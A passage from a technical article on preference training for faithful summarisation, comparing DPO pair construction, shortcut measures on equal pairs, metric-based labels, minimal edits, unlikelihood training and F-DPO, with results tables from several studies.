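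This test misses shortcuts that appear late. If padding always comes at the end of a rejected summary, the openings look identical, but the model can still distinguish the full summaries. Comparing the end of each summary, or plotting the margin token by token, would reveal the shortcut.

### Measuring margins on equal pairs

After training, equal pairs give a direct measure of reliance on a shortcut, because any margin between their summaries must come from features such as length and style. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, average the squared margins over N such pairs that they kept out of training:

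E = (1/N) Σ m_n²

Here m_n is the margin on pair n. Squaring the margins stops opposite preferences from cancelling. Margins of 3 and −3 average to zero, which looks like indifference, but their mean square is 9.

The researchers tested the measure on a new version of the hotel task from the earlier work on tie training. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct now had to prefer one full hotel description over another. In training, seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, usually pointed to the better hotel. To make an equal pair, they copied a description and replaced those seven details with another hotel's. The table shows averages over three runs.

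| Training | Accuracy, details unrelated to quality | Accuracy, details favour the worse hotel | Mean squared margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs | 73.4% | 30.5% | 27.38 |
| With 500 equal pairs chosen at random | 85.7% | 74.6% | 5.12 |
| With the 500 equal pairs that had the largest margins | 92.9% | 92.1% | 1.38 |
| With all 2,000 equal pairs | 95.8% | 95.3% | 0.48 |
| With all 2,000, continuing from the DPO model | 86.9% | 80.2% | 32.75 |

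A mean square of 27.38 corresponds to a typical margin of about 5.2, which is 99.5% confidence under the Bradley-Terry formula that one of two equally good hotels is better. With all the equal pairs, the typical margin fell to 0.7, or 67% confidence.

The last row shows that accuracy alone can mislead. When the researchers continued training from the finished DPO model instead of starting afresh, accuracy rose on both tests, but so did the mean squared margin. The same happened in a second task, where the model had to prefer safe answers and the shortcut was the number of emojis. Accuracy with the emojis unrelated to safety rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, while the mean squared margin rose from 20.69 to 24.65.

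One possible explanation is that further training enlarged all the margins, including the justified ones. Doubling every margin quadruples the measure without changing any choices. A developer could correct for this by dividing the measure by the mean squared margin on matched pairs. A falling ratio would mean that facts count for more relative to the shortcut.

A model that has learned the shortcut in reverse scores well in the accuracy column where the details favour the worse hotel, but gains nothing in the column where they are unrelated to quality. The summarisation equivalent is a pair of test sets, one in which the faithful summary is always longer and one in which length is unrelated to faithfulness.

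### Choosing corrective pairs by their margins

The same margins show which equal pairs are worth adding to the training data. If the model is already indifferent between two summaries, training on them changes nothing. For the log-linear model with a normal distribution of style differences, Moya and colleagues show that the expected reduction in reliance on the shortcut is proportional to

m · tanh(m/2)

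where m is the pair's margin. An equal pair with a margin of 2 should help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2. The formula describes the effect of giving each pair a small weight, but the ranking remained useful at the full weights they used in training.

In the hotel task, 300 pairs chosen this way worked better than 750 random ones when the details favoured the worse hotel. In the emoji task, when the emojis favoured the unsafe answer, 500 chosen pairs gave 68.4% accuracy and 500 random ones gave 59.3%. The method needs only the log probabilities of the two texts under the trained and reference models. Another method, which estimates each pair's effect from gradients and needs more compute, did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis.

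In the emoji task, correcting with all 2,000 equal pairs lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the shortcut had been helping on those pairs. A developer who checked only this accuracy would probably reject the better model.

Both tasks had a known shortcut and pairs that were equal by construction, and neither involved writing summaries. With real summaries, a checker may wrongly pass an unfaithful summary as equal to a faithful one, and a model sensitive to the factual error will give that pair a large margin. Choosing pairs by margin would then favour those the checker got wrong, and giving them random labels would train the model to ignore factual errors. Someone should recheck the facts in the selected pairs before training.

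### Changing style and facts separately

Equal pairs measure the effect of style but not of facts. To compare the two effects, the developer can write four summaries of each document, using each of two styles once with a correct fact and once with an incorrect one. For the footbridge, the short version is the 16-word chosen summary and the long version is the 28-word rewrite from the section on style. Each appears once with "two" supports and once with "four". The implicit rewards here are invented.

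| Version | "Two" supports | "Four" supports |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Long | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Correcting the number adds 0.1, while shortening the text adds 1.0, so this model would prefer the short summary with the wrong number to the long one with the right number. It still gets both same-style comparisons right, so its perfect accuracy on matched pairs would not reflect how weakly it prefers the correct number.

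Averages over many documents matter more than any single case. Using several rewriters also helps, because if one language model writes every long version, the test measures the reaction to that model's phrasing as well as to length. A rewrite can also accidentally add or drop a claim.

### Testing on errors from real models

Even if all of these tests succeed on synthetic errors, the results may not apply to the mistakes a summariser makes. Goyal and Durrett's detectors, for example, did far worse on real errors than on synthetic ones. The developer therefore needs a test set of model-written summaries that people have checked.

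Two older test sets, CoGenSumm and XSumFaith, are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, tests models on 400 CoGenSumm examples, which come from CNN/Daily Mail articles, and 1,250 XSumFaith examples, which Maynez and colleagues labelled. The task in both is to judge whether an article supports a summary. According to the report, word overlap is a weaker clue on XSum because its summaries copy less. If people judged one summary of an article faithful and another unfaithful, the developer can use the two as a preference pair and measure training accuracy on it.

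These pairs should also be checked with the length-only rule and the source-blind classifier, since the summaries come from different systems whose outputs differ in length and style. The systems are also several years old, and current models make different mistakes. A few hundred labelled summaries from the developer's own starting model would be a better but more expensive test.

### Comparing new summaries at equal length

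In the last test, the developer has the models from before and after training summarise the same new documents. The developer then compares faithfulness among summaries of similar length, since shorter summaries tend to contain fewer errors.

Measuring faithfulness separately for short and long summaries, before and after training, shows whether an overall gain comes only from a change in length. Suppose 90% of short summaries and 60% of long ones are faithful both before and after training, but the share of short summaries rises from 20% to 80%. Overall faithfulness then rises from 66% to 84%, although the model has not improved within either group.

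*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses this kind of split to compare two detectors, dividing texts into four equal groups by length. The same detector is ahead in every group, with AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980, while the other's are 0.894 to 0.968. But texts in the longest group range from 174 to 854 characters, so length still varies almost fivefold within it. The same detector also led among the longest tenth of the texts, but 31 texts are too few to be sure.

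Splitting summaries by length has another weakness, because a model may write short summaries mainly for simple documents. Asking both models for about 40 words on every document avoids this if they comply. A second comparison without a length limit shows what users would get. Both comparisons should also report completeness.

The developer also has to check the metric. In the same study, the errors of the judge model, the weaker of the two detectors, correlated with text length at 0.17. Faujdar and Kadvani give a more extreme example from HaluEval's summaries. Their entailment detector received only the first 800 characters of each document, while the median document had 3,458, and the detector's AUROC was 0.567. Checking each summary sentence against every part of the document raised the AUROC to 0.683 with the same model. A training method could easily look useless if the metric leaves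 out most of the source.

A method can get a good F1 score by flagging nearly everything. In the same experiment, BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, had the highest F1 score in the main comparison for finding hallucinated summaries, at 0.658. But it flagged nearly everything as hallucinated, and its AUROC was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing.

Using several metrics helps, because AlignScore and FactCC can disagree about whether the same model has improved. Human raters should then judge the faithfulness of a random sample without knowing which model wrote each summary. With 100 summaries per model, a faithfulness rate near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. That is precise enough to expose a large false gain, but confirming a small real gain would take a larger sample.

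## Building pairs that differ only in their facts

The corrections described so far change the loss or add other pairs to offset the flawed ones. A developer can also try to build pairs that need no correction. The two summaries in each pair should differ in little besides their facts, and the label should depend only on those facts. Two studies of summarisation, the second a reply to the first, show what happens when a dataset meets only one of these conditions.

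### A label that records the decoder

A decoder is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several partial summaries at once, keeps the most probable results, and ends with a ranked list of whole summaries. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, and a higher temperature setting makes unlikely tokens come up more often.

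*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae et al., 2024) uses one model to generate both summaries in each pair. The beam search output is always chosen and a randomly sampled one is always rejected. Beam search gives more faithful summaries on average, so nobody checks the individual pairs, and the label records which decoding method produced each summary.

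Using a single model avoids the contrast between human and machine prose, but these decoding methods introduce strong differences of their own. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Choi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 5, which produced text so random that it is easy to reject without reading the post. On the Reddit posts of TL;DR, the beam search summaries averaged 89.19 on AlignScore and the sampled ones 24.66. The two summaries of a post shared almost no two-word sequences (a ROUGE-2 of 0.41 out of 100).

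The table shows how GPT-J did after DPO on different combinations. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference summaries.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 89.21 | 26.74 |
| Beam search | Sampled | 91.61 | 26.10 |
| Greedy | Sampled | 90.57 | 26.87 |
| Sampled | Beam search | 87.59 | 27.24 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 51.96 | 0.87 |

In the fourth row, training GPT-J to prefer near-random text over its own best summaries lowered its score by only 1.6 points, while training with the intended labels raised it by 2.4. Pairs this far apart seem to have little effect on what the model normally writes, whichever way they are labelled. But in the last row, where the pairs were beam search and greedy summaries that resemble each other, the same rule ruined the model.

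Choi and colleagues suggest that the similar pairs confused the model. They recommend dissimilar pairs, which helped most of the models they tested. Mistral-7B's AlignScore rose from 87.85 to 92.12 on TL;DR and from 66.31 to 68.58 on XSum news articles.

The rule also led the model to copy from the posts. A further experiment repeated the training three times, each time using the latest model's beam search output as the chosen summary. With each round, the summaries took more of their wording from the posts. After the third, the summary of a post about becoming an anaesthetist began with the post's title, "Any doctors or med students lurking?" Faithfulness rose too, but the copying would be a drawback for a developer who wanted summaries in fresh words.

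### Two metrics in place of the decoder rule

Ye and colleagues also have one model write both summaries, but they make the pairs similar and label them by content:

1. The model writes two summaries of a document, either the two highest-ranked beam search results or the top result and a greedy one.
2. Two factuality metrics score both. SBERTScore measures how close each summary sentence is in meaning to the nearest source sentence, and SummaC tests whether source sentences entail it.
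3. The pair goes into the training set only if both metrics prefer the same summary.

Both metrics take little compute, but they make mistakes. With BART on XSum, they disagreed on 28.6% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent and each metric is right with probability a, they disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), so a is about 0.83. The labels they agree on would then be right about 96% of the time. The metrics probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the 96% figure.

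With the most similar pairs, dropping the disputed ones raised BART's AlignScore from 78.5 to 86.6. This filter helped in 11 of 16 cases across four models, two datasets and two ways of pairing. Four of the five exceptions were on TL;DR, where scores were often above 94 without the filter.

The main comparison uses BART on XSum. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 61.9 on AlignScore. The table shows the scores after DPO, with the similarity of the pairs on a scale up to 100.

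| Summaries in each pair | Similarity | Decoder rule | Metric labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second beam search results | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Beam search and greedy | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Beam search and sampled | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

### Why labels and similarity both matter

In the second row, both methods start from the same kind of pair, but one lost 25.6 points while the other, which used metric labels, gained 24.2. Similarity within the pairs therefore can't have caused the loss.

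The starting scores explain part of this. BART's first and second beam search results averaged 61.9 and 61.5, so a summary's rank is almost no guide to its faithfulness. Labels based on rank are close to random with respect to the facts, and the model ended where it began. When metrics determine the labels, either summary can score higher. If the first result wins only about half the time, rank no longer predicts the label, and the model has to learn from some other difference that does.

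Sampled summaries averaged only 19.2, so beam search summaries will win most comparisons however the pairs are judged. The metric labels therefore largely match the decoder rule and add little to it, which may be why the two methods score closest together in the last row.

The collapse in the second row is harder to explain, because beam search was slightly more faithful than greedy decoding there (61.9 against 58.9). Length is one possible explanation. In the formula that both papers print, beam search ranks summaries by total log probability, which falls with every extra token. Beam search may therefore produce shorter summaries, and always preferring its output would reward brevity in pairs that otherwise hardly differ. GPT-J's ROUGE-L of 0.87 after the same kind of training is consistent with very short or empty summaries, but also with gibberish. Neither study reports summary lengths,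 and much decoding software divides the total log probability by length, which weakens the bias towards short summaries.

Ye and colleagues also plotted how often BART preferred the right summary in the evaluation pairs during training. For the decoder rule on similar pairs, the curve stayed nearly flat, and they conclude that the model learned little from this data. Such a curve gives a developer good reason to suspect the labels. But the model trained on beam search and greedy pairs got far worse, so training can harm the summaries even when the curve is flat.

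### How much of the gain comes from similarity

The table doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the decoder changed too. Sampled summaries are less like their partners than greedy ones, but they are also less fluent and less like the model's output under beam search, which Ye and colleagues used for the final test. Any of these differences could explain the drop from 86.1 to 72.0. The 66.4 for the decoder rule comes from a separate experiment by Choi and colleagues, so that row compares two different training set-ups.

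Comparing the two kinds of similar pair is cleaner. With filtered metric labels, the closer pairs did better in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and the looser pairs in the other four. The largest gap favoured the looser pairs, with GPT-J on XSum reaching 75.8 with pairs at 77.3 similarity and 70.9 with pairs at 97.3. Ye and colleagues suggest that an average similarity of about 70 may be enough, which seems fair, though no experiment covered the range between 35 and 73.

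Whether the decoder rule helps also depends on the metric. When Ye and colleagues applied it to GPT-J on XSum, using similar pairs, AlignScore fell from 59.7 to 53.5 while FactCC rose from 62.4 to 73.8. FactCC rose for all four models on that dataset. The metric labels scored higher than the decoder rule on both measures (for GPT-J, 75.8 on AlignScore and 80.6 on FactCC), so the claim that they work better than the decoder rule looks better supported than the claim that the decoder rule does harm.

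AlignScore and FactCC both estimate entailment, as does SummaC, one of the metrics used to choose the labels, so some of the gain may come from learning to write summaries that entailment models score highly. ChatGPT, which Ye and colleagues used as a separate check, also rated many more summaries as error-free after training, but no human judged the results.

### A preference for saying less

Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare summaries for overall quality. Their summaries beat the decoder rule's in all eight comparisons but lost to the supervised model's in seven of eight, even though they had instructed GPT-4o-mini to choose the more faithful summary if neither was good. Their share of wins against the supervised model ranged from 39.0% to 51.4%.

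The judge's stated reasons were mostly about detail, and Ye and colleagues accept that their models had dropped some to reduce the risk of error. ROUGE-L for BART on XSum fell from 36.4 to 33.9, which is consistent with lost detail. But their formula measures how much of the reference's wording a summary recovers, so new phrasing would also lower the score.

So a shortcut may have survived the matching. Take these two summaries of the footbridge article:

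> Harwick will close the Mill Lane footbridge for repairs after engineers found corrosion in two supports.

> Harwick will close the Mill Lane footbridge for repairs after engineers found corrosion in its supports.

Both summaries are faithful and 16 words long, and a similarity score would put them close to 100. The second is less specific. A metric that scores vague statements slightly higher will prefer it, and since the labels depend only on which score is higher, a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. If two metrics share this bias, they will agree and the filter will keep the pair. After enough pairs like this, the model learns to leave out numbers.

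SBERTScore and SummaC could well share this bias, because both compare summary sentences with source sentences, and a summary sentence that combines facts from several source sentences matches none of them fully. The footbridge summaries above take the closure from one sentence of the article and the corrosion from another. "The Harwick town council voted to close the Mill Lane footbridge" would match a single source sentence more reliably.

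A developer could require a minimum difference in scores and also match the amount of checkable content, as VERI-DPO does. Measuring completeness after training would show whether this worked. Ye and colleagues did not measure it directly, so it is unclear how much of the 24.7-point gain came from leaving things out.

### Minimal edits

Changing a single fact in a finished summary gives the most closely matched pair. If "two" becomes "four" in the first footbridge summary, the 14 words before it are identical in both versions. Each of those words has the same context, so its probability is the same in both versions and cancels in the margin. The margin then depends only on the probabilities of "two" and "four" and of "supports" after each, so the model can't use length or opening words to separate the summaries.

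The edit can still leave a clue, such as a clumsy join. To offset this, a developer can also make a harmless edit to the chosen summary, such as changing "repairs" to "repair work". People can also check the edits. Huang and colleagues mention SummEdits, a 2023 protocol that produces more natural-sounding errors and has people verify them.

Minimal edits have not yet clearly succeeded with DPO. In TrueBrief, pairs with only entity errors did no better than pairs with no injected errors. The problem may be which errors the edits introduce.

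Adams and colleagues' calibration-set study has the best evidence on that question, though it used contrastive learning. For each document, they had six correct summaries and 60 incorrect ones made with entity swaps and mask-and-fill. Memory limits allowed only two of each per training example, so they compared rules for choosing which to use. These are the average changes across clinical, chemical and biomedical documents, in standard deviations.

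| Rule for picking the summaries | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.128 | −0.104 |
| Largest gap in faithfulness | +0.114 | −0.166 |
| Smallest gap in faithfulness | +0.149 | −0.074 |
| Incorrect ones unlikely, correct ones likely | +0.083 | −0.013 |
| Incorrect ones likely, correct ones unlikely | +0.179 | −0.050 |

Picking for the largest gap did worse than picking at random. The smallest gap did better on average, though the largest was slightly ahead on the clinical documents (0.313 against 0.297). The advantage of likely errors, in the last row, is consistent with Ye and colleagues' results, where the rejected summary was also one the model might well have written.

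However, it doesn't test minimal edits, because even the lighter versions swapped half the entities or masked a quarter of the noun phrases. The rules also change several properties of the training examples at once.

### Training on the unfaithful words alone

Huang and colleagues train on 111,897 individual model-written summaries instead of pairs. Training raises the probability of the faithful summaries in the usual way. In the unfaithful ones, it acts only on the spans that GPT-4o marked as errors.

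Their steadiest method is unlikelihood training, which adds this loss for each unfaithful summary:

− ε Σ log( 1 − p(y_t) )

The sum runs over the marked tokens only, p(y_t) is the probability of a token given the document and the preceding words, and ε sets the weight of the unfaithful examples. If a summary has 40 sound tokens and two bad ones, the 40 sound ones add nothing to the sum. It therefore can't reward the length and style of a rejected summary in the way DPO can.

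A simpler method, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training loss on the same tokens. Both methods push down the score from which the model computes a token's probability, p. In unlikelihood training the push is proportional to p, so it fades as the token becomes rare, whereas in gradient ascent it is proportional to 1 − p and keeps growing. This may be why gradient ascent worked only with ε at about 0.01 and left the model unable to write coherent text at higher values. Unlikelihood training still improved the summaries with ε at 0.7.

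The third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second copy's. The table gives G-Eval scores on SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues. In G-Eval, GPT-4o rates how consistent a summary is with its source.

| Model | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
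|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 4.170 | 4.176 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 4.528 | 4.546 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |

The first column is a fair baseline because it uses the same faithful summaries, so the gains over it come from the unfaithful ones. It is less clear how much the span labels contribute. In task vector negation, as Huang and colleagues describe it, the second copy of the model trains on whole unfaithful summaries, and this method did best on the two larger models.

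GPT-4o both marked the spans and gave these scores. AlignScore, which is independent of GPT-4o, also rose in every case in the table. Huang and colleagues say the reliability of the span labels is an open question, and they did not compare their methods with DPO.

Their training may also lead models to include less information. In one dialogue, Pam asks Robert to collect balloons for a birthday because she has to shop, cook and clean. The baseline summary wrongly has Robert providing the store's address. After unlikelihood training, the summary correctly has him asking for it, but it omits Pam's other chores and is 37 words long instead of 45. This is only one example, but Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern.

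The marked spans could also supply better DPO pairs if a second model corrected each span and left the rest of the summary alone. The two summaries would then differ only in the corrected spans, and the rejected one would contain a real error. Huang and colleagues' dataset doesn't contain such corrections, which they give as the reason they could not try token-level contrastive learning.

### Correcting the labels and demanding a larger margin

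A developer may want to keep a dataset's existing human preferences wherever they don't conflict with the facts. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose F-DPO for this case in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. A judge model marks each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. If both answers have the same mark, the original preference stands. They tested F-DPO on general questions and instructions.

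F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer:

− log σ( margin − βλ )

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend λ = 100. With that setting and an illustrative β of 0.1, the margin must reach about 10 before the loss becomes small. At a margin of 5, the factor 1 − σ that scales a pair's influence is still 0.993, compared with 0.007 in ordinary DPO, where the pair would have almost no further influence.

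F-DPO's larger margin helps if the facts take longer to learn than the style. But the model can use any difference between the answers to reach that margin. If the hallucinated answers are also longer or more polished, F-DPO rewards the model for using that difference, and does so for longer than DPO would. This is a risk in this dataset because some of the hallucinated answers are synthetic. A language model wrote them from a prompt that told it to add two or three errors and sound fluent and confident, but set no limit on length.

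Both parts of the method seem to contribute. After ordinary DPO, the judge scored 8.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers as hallucinated. That share fell to 3.6% with swapped labels alone, 3.2% with the larger margin alone and 0.8% with both. For summaries, swapping labels is easier to recommend than the larger margin, since it removes a known fault without strengthening anything else.

The gains were much smaller outside the researchers' own dataset. Training raised Qwen3-8B's factuality score from 5.26 to 7.90 on their test questions but lowered it from 8.48 to 8.33 on AlpacaEval, a separate set of instructions on which no model gained more than 0.16. Gemma-2-2B got worse even on the original test, with hallucinations rising from 9.8% to 11.6%. But Qwen2.5-14B improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 50.0% to 58.5% on questions with one correct option.

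GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and judged the results, although its factuality scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (0.8). Under its labelling prompt, vague or incomplete answers also count as hallucinated. This would be a mistake for summaries, since a vague summary can be faithful, but it would discourage the model from dropping detail. The choice of judge can apparently lead a model to include more or less detail, whichever loss function is used.

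### The cost of close matching

Two nearly identical summaries may have no factual difference for a model to learn from. Many of the pairs made from BART's first and second beam search results were probably equally faithful, in which case the metrics ranked them by wording or detail. Introducing an error with a minimal edit avoids this problem, because the developer knows which version is wrong.

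Training on similar pairs can also make the model less likely to generate the *chosen* summary. Choi and colleagues cite *Smaug*, by Pal and colleagues (2024), to warn that overly similar pairs can do harm. *Smaug* proposes DPO-Positive, a version of DPO meant to fix such failures.

This could happen through the words that follow an edit. Suppose an edit at the start changes "Harwick" to "Norwick". The next 15 words are the same in both summaries, but their contexts differ by one word. DPO tries to make each of them more likely after "Harwick" and less likely after "Norwick". Because the model's internal representations of the two contexts are nearly the same, these effects mostly cancel, and the net effect can be positive or negative. If it is negative, ordinary words such as "close" and "footbridge" become less likely in the correct summary too. An edit near the end affects fewer words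 in this way. Penalising any fall in the chosen summary's probability would protect against the problem more directly.

Researchers still disagree about how much contrast a pair needs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a study of DPO in general, argues that the quality of the chosen texts limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected text worse adds little once the two contrast enough. On this view, a large contrast helps mostly because it tends to come with better chosen texts.

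When Choi and colleagues took the chosen summaries from a decoder designed for faithfulness, BART's AlignScore on XSum rose to 68.85, compared with 66.42 for ordinary beam search. But the rejected summary mattered far more in Ye and colleagues' experiments. With metric labels, they paired beam-search summaries with either sampled or greedy ones. The beam-search summaries were better on average in both cases, yet replacing the sampled summaries with greedy ones raised the score from 72.0 to 86.1. "Enough contrast" may therefore be the wrong goal for summarisation, at least when the contrast includes fluency and wording as well as facts.

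To separate these factors, researchers could sample many summaries of each document from one model with one decoder, then form close and distant pairs with the same difference in faithfulness and the same number of claims. If training on the close pairs still produced a more faithful summariser than training on the distant pairs, with no loss of completeness, researchers could attribute the improvement to similarity itself.
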